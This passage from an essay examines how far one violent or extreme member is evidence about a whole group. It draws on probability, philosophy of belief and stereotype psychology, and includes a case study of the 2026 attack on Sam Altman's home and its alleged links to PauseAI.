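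Refusing a direct request could reveal more. If half the sympathisers refused, but only a tenth of the others, the probability that a person who refused was a sympathiser would rise to about 36 percent. But people who don't sympathise may refuse because they find the question insulting, and the more accusing it is, the less a refusal reveals. If 40 percent of them refused, the probability would be only about 12 percent. Agreement may not reveal much either, because a sympathiser who fears suspicion has a good reason to agree. Sending Boghossian's signal is risky only for some people, such as those who live among the killer's friends.

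Some supporters have a special reason to speak. If the killer claimed to act for the charity, its spokesperson should disown the murder, because she speaks for the charity. The speaker who called the officials murderers should take it back. Someone whom other would-be attackers admire should speak because they might listen to her. An ordinary supporter has no more duty to issue a statement than anyone else who hears the news, though she should give a straight answer if a friend sincerely asks what she thinks.

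Supporters who do speak should be careful about saying that the killer was never really one of them, because a movement with no membership list cannot expel anyone, and he may have marched with them for years. They can honestly say that he had no authority to act for them and that what he did was wrong.

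## What an extreme member shows about the rest of the group

Even if no other supporter shares the blame for the official's death, the murder may be evidence of what the others are like. A critic might take it as a sign that more of them are willing to kill, or that the average supporter is more hostile than other people. How well the murder supports these claims depends on how many supporters there are, how often other people commit such crimes, and how the critic chose this example. It also depends on whether the other supporters have anything in common with the killer that could lead to murder. The figures about the airport campaign below are invented.

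### Large groups and their worst members

Suppose one person in a million would kill an official over a local dispute, and supporters of a campaign are no more violent than anyone else. The chance that a group of N supporters contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.999999^N. Groups of one million would contain one on average, but some would contain two or three and others none, so the chance is 63 percent. For a group of ten million, it is 99.995 percent.

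A very large group of ordinary people is almost certain to include a killer. To see how much we can learn about a group from one killer, we can compare an ordinary group with one whose members are five times as likely to kill.

| Size of the group | Chance of at least one killer if the group is ordinary | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
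| 100,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 4.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.3% | 1.6 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

Suppose an observer initially saw a 10 percent chance that the campaign was dangerous. By Bayes's rule, learning that it contained a killer would raise this to about 35 percent if the campaign had 10,000 supporters, but only to 15 percent if it had a million. If it had ten million, the observer would learn almost nothing.

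Group size has the same effect on hostility and other traits that come in degrees. Many traits roughly follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with most people near the average and very few far from it. The highest scorer among 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest among a million about 4.9. If men have an average height of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 100 men would be about 193 cm and the tallest of a million about 209 cm, even though both groups have the same average height. People overlook this effect when they judge a national movement against a village campaign by comparing the most hateful supporter of each.

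### Rates and averages

A count of attackers is more informative if we also know the group's size and how common attackers are elsewhere. Suppose ten of the campaign's two million supporters have attacked someone over the airport, a rate of five per million, while the rate for comparable disputes elsewhere is one per million. At the ordinary rate, we would expect two attackers, and the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 20,000. Something about the campaign or the people it attracts therefore probably makes violence more likely.

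Yet 99.9995 percent of the supporters have attacked nobody. Learning that a neighbour supports the campaign raises the probability that she is an attacker from one in a million to five in a million. An opponent who says that supporters are five times as dangerous as other people is right, and so is a supporter who says that practically all of them are harmless. The higher rate matters to police deciding where to look for the next attacker, but it is no reason to avoid the neighbour.

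A single attack can't establish a group's rate of violence. One attacker among 200,000 supporters is five per million, but an ordinary group of that size would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one attacker.

A higher rate of violence is also weak evidence about the average supporter. Suppose hostility to officials follows a bell curve and supporters are on average 0.2 standard deviations more hostile than other people. Then 72 per million supporters would be more than four standard deviations above the average for other people, compared with 32 per million among everyone else. That rate is more than double, yet a randomly chosen supporter would be more hostile than a randomly chosen outsider only 56 percent of the time. The same difference in averages has a larger proportional effect further from the average. If only the most hostile one in a million outsiders became attackers,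 and supporters became attackers at the same level of hostility, an average difference of a third of a standard deviation would make attackers five times as common among supporters.

Average hostility might not differ at all. If supporters had the same average as everyone else but a standard deviation 10 percent larger, the share of people more than four of the general population's standard deviations above that average would be more than four times as high among supporters. The campaign would also contain more unusually gentle people. Real attitudes may not follow a bell curve this far from the average, so these figures show only what is possible. An anonymous survey of ordinary supporters would show what they are like much better than a list of attackers.

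### When one case is evidence about others

One case is evidence about others only as far as they share a cause. If the brakes fail on one car, people who own other cars from the same factory have reason to worry, since their cars may have the same faulty part, but people whose cars are merely the same colour do not.

The same wants, habits and beliefs lie behind the firefighter's past and future acts, so the poisoning is some evidence about his later conduct, even though people behave less consistently than we might expect. Two supporters of a campaign who have never met share much less. Both oppose the airport, but perhaps for different reasons, and they have different tempers, friends and troubles. If the killer acted because of something peculiar to him, his crime is no evidence about the other supporters.

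Suppose, however, that he was one of 1,000 people who went to weekly meetings where a speaker called the officials murderers. Before the shooting, an observer thought there was a 10 percent chance that the meetings were dangerous, meaning that they would lead one in 1,000 attendees to kill, instead of the usual one in a million. The chance of at least one killer among the 1,000 is 63 percent if the meetings are dangerous and 0.1 percent if they are not. That makes a killer about 630 times as likely if the meetings are dangerous, so the observer should now be almost 99 percent sure that they are. The estimated risk from each of the other attendees rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, while the estimate for supporters who stayed away does not change.

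The killer may also have belonged to a gym with 1,000 members. The likelihood ratio for the theory that the gym turns people into killers is also about 630. But hardly anyone would have given this theory more than one chance in a million beforehand, and the murder would raise that only to about 1 in 1,600. An observer therefore needs some reason apart from the murder to think that what the members share could lead to violence. After a political murder, the campaign's opponents and supporters often disagree about whether its ideas could do so.

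The best reason to pay attention to extremists is that whatever causes their acts sometimes affects other members too. A raised rate of violence among a campaign's members is one sign of this, but the campaign may be making people violent, or violent people may be looking for something to join and choosing it. In the second case, closing down the campaign might only send them elsewhere.

Doctrine is another possible cause. If the campaign's handbook said that officials who approve runways deserve to die, everyone who accepted the handbook would have a reason to kill. The handbook would then be better evidence against the campaign than the murder, because it could be dangerous even if nobody had acted on it yet. A critic would still have to show that supporters take the passage seriously, since many old movements have violent texts that most of their members ignore.

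Leaders can also give other members a motive to kill. If they put the killer's portrait on their banners and pay his family a pension, the next volunteer can expect the same. If 30 supporters who knew what the killer had done hid him from the police in their homes for six months, a critic would know of wrongs by 31 people instead of one. The supporters' conduct is direct evidence about them, however much blame they deserve, though some may have hidden him out of fear or because he was a relative.

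### Selective examples

The way someone chooses an example can make it worthless as evidence. Suppose killers are five times as common among supporters of a dangerous campaign as among supporters of an ordinary one. If a pollster picked one supporter at random and he turned out to be a killer, that would be evidence that the campaign was dangerous. But an opponent who searched through ten million supporters for a killer would almost certainly find one in either kind of campaign, so finding him would not be evidence of danger, even if he was the same man the pollster picked.

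Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) opens with a long list of real news stories about cardiologists who had performed unnecessary operations, harassed colleagues or committed worse crimes, and suggests that it takes a special sort of person to be a cardiologist. Alexander, a psychiatrist, then admits that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are less ethical than anyone else. He picked them more or less at random, after one yelled at him for calling late at night about a patient.

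Alexander was developing what Alyssa Vance had called the "Chinese robber fallacy", which is blaming one group for a problem that is just as common in others. People know not to generalise from one example, but he pointed out that a million may be no better. China has more than a billion people, so if one in 1,000 were a robber, there would be over a million Chinese robbers. Someone could describe one of them every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, for more than seven months without showing that Chinese people were unusually likely to rob anyone.

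He recommends asking for rates. He asked readers to recall every story they had heard about police brutality, and then to consider whether the United States had 100,000 police officers or ten million. The same stories would mean a rate 100 times as high with the smaller number, yet many people have a firm opinion about police brutality without knowing how many officers there are. He also cited a 2015 poll in which 58 percent of likely voters said there was a war on police in America. That year was on course to be one of the two safest since 1887, measured by the number of officers shot dead by attackers.

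Alexander's argument shows that a list of examples can't establish that a group is worse than others, but the group may still be worse. Someone who used the argument to dismiss every report of misconduct among cardiologists would also be ignoring evidence, since cardiologists might have a higher rate of misconduct. Examples can also establish things other than rates. One well-documented case may prove that a hospital's system for catching unnecessary operations doesn't work.

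In politics, people call a similar practice "nutpicking". In 2006, the American political blogger Kevin Drum asked for a word to describe searching open comment threads to find people who could serve as evidence that liberals were crazy, and one of his readers suggested "nutpicking". In Mother Jones' *Go Forth and Nutpick No More* (2019), he recalled his argument that the practice is "almost self-discrediting", because if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence a critic can find, the views can't be very widespread.

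Weak examples of a group's extremism can be evidence in the group's favor, but only if the critic searched thoroughly and would have used any stronger example they found. A lazy critic may quote an anonymous commenter when a senator has said the same thing.

Paul D. Miller, a professor of international affairs at Georgetown University, defends some nutpicking in The Dispatch's *Vocal Minorities vs. the Exhausted Majority*. He accepts that people overestimate how extreme their opponents are. In one survey, Democrats guessed that half of Republicans thought properly controlled immigration could be good for America, but more than 80 percent did. In another, conservatives guessed that 61 percent of liberals wanted to abolish law enforcement, more than twice the true figure.

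Miller thinks it's a mistake to be reassured by these findings. Small, committed minorities influence party primaries, the media and public policy far out of proportion to their size, and moderates are often afraid to contradict them. He therefore calls it "entirely rational" for conservatives to nutpick and fear the left, and for liberals to do the same with the right. Even if most of a party's voters are reasonable, they vote for a movement that doesn't condemn its most extreme members and often gives them a platform.

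Miller and Drum are mostly talking about different people. Drum's commenters have no power, so their opinions matter only as evidence of what other liberals think, and that evidence is weak. Miller's activists matter because of what they can make a party do. A voter could know that only 8 percent of a party's supporters want some policy and still reasonably fear that policy if those 8 percent choose the candidates. That would be a reason to worry about what the party will do in office, but not to think badly of the other 92 percent.

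Miller's defence therefore doesn't cover a critic who picks an extremist without showing that the extremist has influence. Miller partly concedes this when he asks for polls on how many people act as gatekeepers and what they believe. Such polls would let critics measure the extremists' influence instead of assuming it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the authorities had charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July, so no court had decided by then whether he was guilty.

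The accused had posted on a public online server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems because it thinks they could be catastrophic. Some people blamed the movement. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of these groups, who said that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young and anxious followers even without explicit calls for violence. She asked how long the people behind it expected to avoid responsibility. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

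In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and called attempts to discredit the wider movement opportunistic. It said the suspect had joined its server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had attended no events and had no role in the group.

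If he is guilty, the rate of violence depends almost entirely on whom we count as belonging to the movement.

| People counted | How many there are | Attackers | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults who want to pause advanced AI | Over 130 million, if PauseAI is right that most people do | 1 | Less than 0.01 |
| Members of PauseAI's public server | Unknown, but suppose 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
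| People with a role in PauseAI | Unknown | 0 | 0 |

The table counts only this attack. The 10,000 figure is invented, and even the true number would be hard to interpret, because critics looked at this server only after learning that the suspect had posted there. If he had posted about AI on a chess server, they would have had no reason to calculate a rate for chess players.

There is also no good figure to compare these rates with. Researchers usually sort political attacks in the United States into broad categories that don't fit a dispute about AI well. McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, found that left-wing violence had risen over a decade from very low levels but was still well below historic levels of right-wing and jihadist violence. Even these broad counts are disputed. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing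 Terrorism and Political Violence*, argued that a recently published report had "fatal analytic flaws". Turning a count of attacks into a rate also requires an estimate of how many people hold the views in question.

Looking for shared causes is more useful here. PauseAI's rules prohibit violence, so the attack did not follow its doctrine. Its leaders condemned the attack and banned the suspect rather than rewarding him. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another prominent critic of the industry, said violence had no place in the debate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). There is also no sign that members sheltered the suspect. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but PauseAI said it stopped once it realised investigators might need them. Much of this account comes from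 PauseAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, but the police could check most of it.

Weiss-Blatt's claim about the rhetoric could apply to the rest of the group, because many supporters have heard the same warnings. In a message from December 2025, the suspect wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This suggests that he felt the urgency the warnings convey, although "act" could mean joining a protest. Her claim could be true even though nearly everyone who hears the warnings remains peaceful, since a cause of violence may affect only one listener in a million. To test it, researchers would have to compare people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't, which a single case doesn't allow. If Weiss-Blatt is right, campaigners have a reason to choose their words carefully, but it wouldn't follow that the warnings are false or that other people who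 believe them are dangerous.

According to another group, Stop AI, the suspect joined its online forum some months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting. He may have become interested in violence before he heard of these groups, or during his time on PauseAI's server. Nobody has published enough about his earlier life to say which.

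A critic could make a stronger case against Stop AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a cofounder of the group was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. A founder has more influence than someone who posts 34 messages, and one member's threat is better evidence about a small group than about a large one. But Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. PauseAI's American branch had already expelled both of Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law in their protests. These events are a reason to judge the two groups separately, as Lubrano advised.

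Other facts could change this conclusion. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that detectives were trying to identify a young woman who had asked the suspect's hotel for a late checkout on his behalf. If she helped him and they met through one of the groups, investigators would have more reason to look at other members. New details about the suspect's mental health emerged at the July hearing. If an illness explains most of what he did, the attack is weaker evidence about people who merely share his opinions. On the evidence so far, the attack gives almost no reason to think that ordinary supporters of a pause are violent.

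### Whether high stakes call for more evidence

Judging a group by one member can do terrible harm. In June 2026, after a knife attack in Belfast, the authorities charged a Sudanese man who had claimed asylum in Britain. Masked men then set fire to several homes that they believed housed immigrants (Melley, 2026, *What to know about the stabbing that set off fiery riots*). Firefighters had to rescue people from the burning buildings.

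Some philosophers conclude that we need more evidence for a belief when being wrong would be morally worse. They call this view moral encroachment, because moral considerations encroach on what it is reasonable to believe. On the traditional view, what it is reasonable to believe depends only on whether the evidence makes the belief likely to be true.

Rima Basu discusses a waiter who concludes from tipping statistics that a Black diner will leave a small tip. She argues that the waiter can wrong the diner just by believing this, even if it is true, because people owe it to one another not to reduce anyone to what is typical of their race. Because of this potential wrong, the waiter needs more evidence to justify the belief.

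Renée Bolinger's version concerns what people accept, meaning what they treat as settled when deciding how to act. She allows that statistics can make someone confident of a claim about a stranger, but argues that accepting the claim on that basis alone can be unreasonable if a mistake would harm the stranger. Her argument is stronger when many people rely on the same stereotype, because their mistakes then repeatedly harm the same people.

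Georgi Gardiner replies that we don't need moral encroachment to explain what is wrong with such beliefs. Prejudiced people usually reason badly by ordinary standards, for example by ignoring base rates or what they know about the person in front of them. If the evidence makes something 80 percent likely, it is reasonable to think it 80 percent likely, even if that is unwelcome. Gardiner thinks morality can still affect what we choose to investigate and dwell on.

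Gardiner's reply is enough in the case of violent extremists. If five in a million supporters of the campaign are attackers, it would be absurd by any standard of evidence to believe that a particular supporter is one. Likewise, the Belfast rioters had no good evidence that the people in those houses had done anything wrong, and being certain that every resident was an immigrant would not have given them any.

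The disagreement matters more for traits that are common in a group. Suppose 80 percent of the campaign's supporters admit in an anonymous survey that they would lie to a public inquiry to stop the airport. An official running the inquiry knows only that a witness, Nadia, supports the campaign. Basu would say the official may wrong Nadia by concluding that she will lie. Gardiner could agree that he shouldn't conclude this, but for the simpler reason that there is a 20 percent chance she won't lie. Bolinger would allow him to be 80 percent confident that she will lie, but not to treat the matter as settled and refuse to hear her.

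Basu's view has a problem when the stakes are high on both sides. If a supporter posts what may be a threat, treating him as a murderer would seriously wrong him if he is innocent, but dismissing the threat could get someone killed. Requiring more evidence before believing he is dangerous protects him but puts the person he may be threatening at greater risk. The police can avoid the dilemma by thinking it 5 percent likely that he means it and visiting him anyway. The stakes then affect what they do and how gently they do it, while the evidence alone determines how likely they think an attack is. This fits well with Bolinger's view, which concerns what people rely on when they act. The official can do the same with Nadia by hearing her evidence and checking it against the documents, as he should with any witness who has an interest in the outcome.

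## How people in fact judge groups by their extreme members

A careful observer who found one killer among ten million people would learn almost nothing about the group. Psychologists have tested what ordinary observers do, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people gave an odd act less weight when it came from a group than from an individual. In others, people thought worse of a whole group because of a single member. Differences in what the researchers showed participants and asked them to judge explain most of this apparent conflict.

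### Odd acts by individuals and groups

Hamilton and Sherman (1996), in *Perceiving Persons and Groups*, argued that people expect more unity from an individual than from a group. They assume an individual has one coherent personality, so they try to fit everything he does into a single impression. How much they do this with a group depends on its entitativity, or how united it seems. On this theory, people judge a close family much as they would judge one person, but they don't judge the passengers on a bus that way.

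Susskind, Maurer and colleagues (1999), in *Perceiving Individuals and Groups*, tested the theory by having students read 16 everyday acts, such as doing 100 sit-ups before bed or winning a chess tournament. Some students read that one man had done all of them. Others read that each act came from a different member of a close group of friends, or from a different student chosen at random. The students then rated how athletic, sociable, politically active and intelligent the man or the group was, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.98 for the individual, 5.29 for the friends and 4.92 for the random collection. Students also answered faster about the individual (4.7 seconds against 6.2), which suggests they had formed an opinion of him while reading.

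The lower ratings for groups may simply reflect good reasoning. A man who does four athletic things is probably athletic, but if four of 16 friends do one athletic thing each, the average friend may not be.

In a second experiment, Susskind and colleagues described someone as, for example, unintelligent, and then reported that he had won a chess tournament. Participants had to continue the sentence in their own words. When one person had done everything, surprising acts prompted participants to offer explanations, such as that his opponent was ill. Surprising acts did not have this effect when each act came from a different member of a group. People who know about the firefighter's rescues will likewise want to know why he killed his uncle, but if one supporter of a peaceful campaign kills someone, they can just conclude that supporters differ.

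*The Least Likely Act* (Morewedge and Todorov, 2012) found a larger difference. Participants saw a woman choose four pens, one of them an unusual pink one, and then predicted which of four ordinary pens she would choose next. Of these participants, 64.3 percent predicted the pink pen. Other participants saw the same four choices, each made by a different woman in a group. Only 25 percent of them predicted that a member of the group would choose pink, the rate expected from guessing.

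None of these experiments involved a serious wrong. People often give wrongs extra weight when they judge individuals, and they may do the same with groups, so these findings may not hold for acts such as murder. Morewedge and Todorov also expected people to give too much weight to odd acts by members of very close-knit groups.

### Groups condemned for one member

In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had participants read a long, unflattering story about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. They told some participants that she had claimed for a typical length of time, and others that most recipients stopped much sooner. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made participants' attitudes less favourable whichever they had been told.

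In another experiment, Hamill and her colleagues showed participants an interview with a man they took to be a prison guard. He came across as humane in one version and brutal in the other. Participants who saw the brutal guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that he was unlike most guards. This is much closer than the pens to judging a movement by an extremist.

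Something other than the lurid details may have persuaded them. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed research on vivid information in 1982 and found little evidence that vividness alone makes a message more persuasive, but case histories often influenced people more than statistics did.

Extreme members can also distort people's memory of a group. Myron Rothbart and colleagues (1978) had participants read about 50 men, ten of whom had committed crimes. For some participants the crimes were fairly minor, while for others they included murder. Those who had read about the worse crimes later remembered more criminals. Similarly, participants remembered more men over six feet tall when the tall men were extremely tall. Rothbart and colleagues explained both results by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

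David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed in 1976 that people can see a difference between two groups when there isn't one. Participants read about 26 acts by members of Group A and 13 by members of Group B. Eight of Group A's acts and four of Group B's were bad, so the proportion was the same in both. But participants attributed about half of the bad acts to Group B, which had done only a third of them. In a second experiment, good acts were the rare ones, and participants attributed too many of them to Group B. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory correlation. The usual explanation, according to Macmillan, is that people notice and remember a rare act by a member of a small group because both are uncommon.

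Other researchers have repeated the finding many times. Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson combined the existing experiments in 1990 and found a reliable effect of moderate size, which was stronger when the rare acts were bad. The explanation is less certain. Klaus Fiedler pointed out that people would make the same mistake if they remembered both groups imperfectly, because they have less information about the smaller one. Suppose an observer starts by assuming that half of any group's acts are bad, and gives this assumption as much weight as ten observed acts. She would then estimate that 36 percent of Group A's acts were bad (13 out of 36) and 39 percent of Group B's (9 out of 23), without paying special attention to anything. Someone who knows little about a small movement could likewise judge it too harshly just because she has seen less evidence to correct her low expectations.

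People can also overestimate the size of a group whose members stand out. In experiments described in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, participants saw sets of faces that were 45 percent Black and estimated, on average, that most of the faces were Black. When the minority made up 25 percent of the faces, participants overestimated a Black minority much more than a white one, so rarity is not the only thing that makes people notice a group's members.

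### Why the results differ

The participants in these experiments had very different information.

| Research | What participants learned | What they judged | Effect of the unusual members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and Todorov | Choices by four members, one of them odd | What a member would choose next | No extra weight for the odd choice |
| Rothbart and colleagues | Descriptions of 50 men, ten of them criminals | How many were criminals | Higher estimates when the crimes were worse |
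| Hamilton and Gifford | 39 acts by members of two groups | How many bad acts each group did | Too many attributed to the smaller group |
| Hamill and colleagues | A detailed account of one member | The group in general | Opinions moved towards that member |

Participants who saw four women choose pens knew that three had made ordinary choices, so giving each woman equal weight led them to a reasonable estimate of a 25 percent chance of pink. But most people hear of a small campaign only when a supporter does something terrible. If the killer is the only supporter they know about, he is their whole sample even if they give him no extra weight. To correct for this, they would have to remember the thousands of supporters who have never been in the news. Hamill's participants made little allowance for other members even when they were given statistics.

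Memory also explains some of the difference. People tend to form an opinion of an individual as they learn about him, but they often form an opinion of a group from memory, and only when someone asks for it. Susskind and colleagues cite experiments in which people formed illusory correlations about groups but not about individuals, and this reliance on memory may be the reason. Someone who reads about a campaign for months may draw no conclusion about its supporters from an attack when it happens. But if a friend later asks her what the supporters are like, the attack may be the first thing she remembers.

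People also generalise more readily from one member when they think the group's members are alike. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 students to imagine exploring a remote island and meeting one or more members of a tribe, all of them brown-skinned and obese. The students then estimated how many of the tribe's men shared each trait. Most thought people in a tribe share a skin colour, and a single man was enough to convince them that nearly all the others were brown. Most also thought weight varies from person to person, and they were more cautious about generalising from one obese man.

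People tend to think members of other groups are more alike than members of their own. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, who showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a young man making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. The students guessed what 100 others at his university would do. They generalised more from one man when they believed he came from the other university. An opponent of the airport campaign who has never met a supporter may therefore infer too much about supporters from the killer, while a supporter who knows dozens of others infers too little.

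Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton (2002), in *Perceived entitativity, stereotype formation and the interchangeability of group members*, found that people transfer traits between members of groups that they see as close-knit. Their method used the fact that people memorise a link between a person and a trait more easily if they have already made that link themselves. Participants drew stronger conclusions about a member from that member's behaviour when the group was loose, and were more likely to apply the trait to the other members when the group was close-knit. If a member of a campaign commits murder, then, whether observers condemn the killer or the whole campaign could depend on how united they think the campaign is.

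According to *Tell Me Where You Live*, people judge close-knit groups more extremely in both directions. One study found more negative impressions of these groups, while another, which used only desirable traits, found more positive ones.

Perceived unity can't be the whole explanation, though. Welfare recipients have no leaders, and most have never met, yet a story about one recipient still lowered participants' opinion of the group. Having only one person to think about probably mattered more in that case.

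### Exceptions and low expectations

People may also treat an extreme member as an exception. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1954 that prejudiced people protect their opinions by "excluding a few favored cases". Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025), in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, studied how different someone has to be before this happens. Participants learned the political opinions of several people, one of whom disagreed with the others to varying degrees. As the disagreement rose to 25 percent, participants began to see the dissenter as a subgroup within the larger group. At 50 percent or more, they tended to place him outside the group.

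Martinez and colleagues also cite earlier findings that moderate exceptions change a stereotype more than extreme ones do, and that exceptions have more effect when they are spread across many members. If so, a murder by one supporter might damage a peaceful campaign's reputation less than several windows broken by different supporters. But this would apply only to people who already think the campaign is peaceful. Someone who thinks its supporters are violent will not see the killer as an exception, and may see the peaceful supporters as exceptions instead.

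This research concerns political opinions rather than crimes, and the results supported only part of its theory. Martinez and colleagues expected participants to become less confident about the group as the dissenter grew more extreme, then more confident again once they no longer saw him as a member. When the researchers measured confidence directly, they found this pattern in only two of the experiments.

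People may also start with a low opinion of groups in general. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*, describes five studies by André Vaz, André Mata and Clayton Critcher. Participants estimated how often people do good things, like helping someone in need, and bad things, like dropping litter. They also said how often a person could do the bad things, or fail to do the good ones, and still be morally adequate. Participants placed themselves well above this threshold, and usually placed a randomly chosen individual above it too. But they placed groups below it, including the individual's own group.

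These opinions are inconsistent. If we know only that a person is a random member of a group, our best estimate of how often he litters is the group's average. Vaz and colleagues found that differences in confidence didn't explain the gap. Participants expected to feel worse about being cynical towards a particular person than towards a group, so they gave the individual the benefit of the doubt. A critic of the airport campaign might similarly find it easy to call its supporters callous but hard to say the same of the supporter next door.

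The studies covered only everyday behaviour, mostly in Western countries, and participants had not heard about any extreme member. So they show that people judge groups harshly from the start, but they don't measure how much one attack changes people's opinion. Still, people with a low opinion of a group may be quicker to accept that its worst member is typical.

### The most distinctive members

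Economists have proposed a model of how stereotypes exaggerate real differences. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, assume that when people think about a group, the types of member that come to mind first are the ones most over-represented in it compared with some other group. To find how representative a type is, we divide its share of the group by its share of the comparison group:

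representativeness = share of the group ÷ share of the comparison group

This is a likelihood ratio, so it measures how strongly a person's type indicates that they belong to the group. In the simplest version of the model, people remember only the few most representative types. Bordalo and colleagues say their results also hold in a milder version, in which people merely give the other types less weight.

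Their main example is the belief that people in Florida are old.

| Age | Share of Florida residents | Share of US residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 23.9% | 26.6% | 0.90 |
| 19–44 | 31.6% | 33.4% | 0.95 |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.5% | 1.02 |
| 65 and over | 17.3% | 13.5% | 1.28 |

The over-65s have the highest ratio, so they come to mind first, but they are the smallest of Florida's four age groups. The largest is people aged 19 to 44. The stereotype is right that Florida has a larger share of old people than the country as a whole, but someone who used it to guess a particular resident's age would usually be wrong.

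Bordalo and colleagues tested the model with pictures of 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green. Participants saw the girls for 15 seconds beside a group of 25 boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers, while for others they wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green. The researchers varied the colours and also asked about the boys. When both groups wore the same colours, 35 percent of participants wrongly thought a group's less common colour was its more common one. The share rose to 46 percent when only that group wore the less common colour.

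In this model, a group's reputation depends partly on what it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the Irish may seem red-haired compared with most other nations but Catholic compared with the Scots. Likewise, supporters of the airport campaign may seem violent next to members of a gardening club but mostly middle-aged next to supporters of a violent student movement.

Suppose, as before, that five in a million supporters of the campaign are attackers, compared with one in a million other people. The ratio is 5 for attackers and just below 1 for peaceful people. In the simplest version of the model, people remember only the most representative type, so they would picture every supporter as an attacker. In the milder version, people who counted each attacker 1,000 times would still think that only about 0.5 percent of supporters were attackers. The model therefore explains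 why an attacker comes to mind, but how badly people misjudge the campaign depends on how much extra weight they give attackers.

It also leaves some mistakes unexplained. If attackers were as common outside the campaign as within it, their ratio would be 1 and they would not be representative of supporters. Hamilton and Gifford's participants saw a difference between two groups that had behaved equally well, so they can't have been exaggerating a real one.

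### Generic sentences

The way people talk about groups may encourage these judgements. Sentences such as "Tigers have stripes", which philosophers call generics, make a general claim without specifying whether it applies to all, most or some members. People accept some generics that are true of very few members. Sarah-Jane Leslie's examples include "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than one mosquito in a hundred does. But people reject "Books are paperbacks", which is true of most books.

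Leslie thinks people generalise especially quickly about things that are dangerous or appalling. This makes sense for survival, because someone who has seen one tiger eat a man should avoid all tigers. She adds that the other members must seem disposed to do the same, as a mosquito that doesn't carry a virus could still pick it up. In *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017), she argues that people generalise in the same way about ethnic and religious groups, as when they conclude from the acts of a few terrorists that Muslims are terrorists. They do so because they think members of such groups share a hidden nature, or essence, so that any of them might do what the worst have done.

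Generics can also encourage this belief in essences. Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) read children and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented and diverse group of people. Some heard sentences like "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard the same things about particular Zarpies. Those who heard the generics were more likely to think that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people who inherited their traits.

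In *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that critics have not yet given good reasons to single out generics as especially harmful, and that generics about social groups can be valuable. People may need them to describe injustice, for example by saying that women earn less than men. Replacing a generic wouldn't necessarily help, since "Many of the campaign's supporters are murderers" is no better than "The campaign's supporters are murderers".

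Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman offer a different explanation of why people accept the sentence about mosquitoes. In their model, how common a property has to be for people to accept such a sentence depends on how common they expect it to be in other groups. Hardly any other animals carry the virus, so it is enough that a small share of mosquitoes do. The over-65s come to represent Florida in a similar way, and the model doesn't need a special rule for danger.

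Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) found some support for both explanations. Participants were more willing to accept generics about invented animals if the property was dangerous or distinctive. They also accepted some generics when only 10 or 30 percent of the animals had the property, but when they heard a generic without figures, they assumed that nearly all the animals had it. A politician could therefore say "These campaigners are dangerous" based on a few cases, and listeners might think he meant almost all of them.

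Leslie's theory plausibly explains how one attack can produce a sweeping belief, but people don't generalise from every horrible act. Few would say "Cardiologists are murderers" after one cardiologist killed someone. Leslie can reply that people don't think other cardiologists are disposed to kill. The explanation then depends largely on whether people believe the rest of a group shares the disposition, and we would still need to know why they believe this about some groups and not others.

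### What reduces the error

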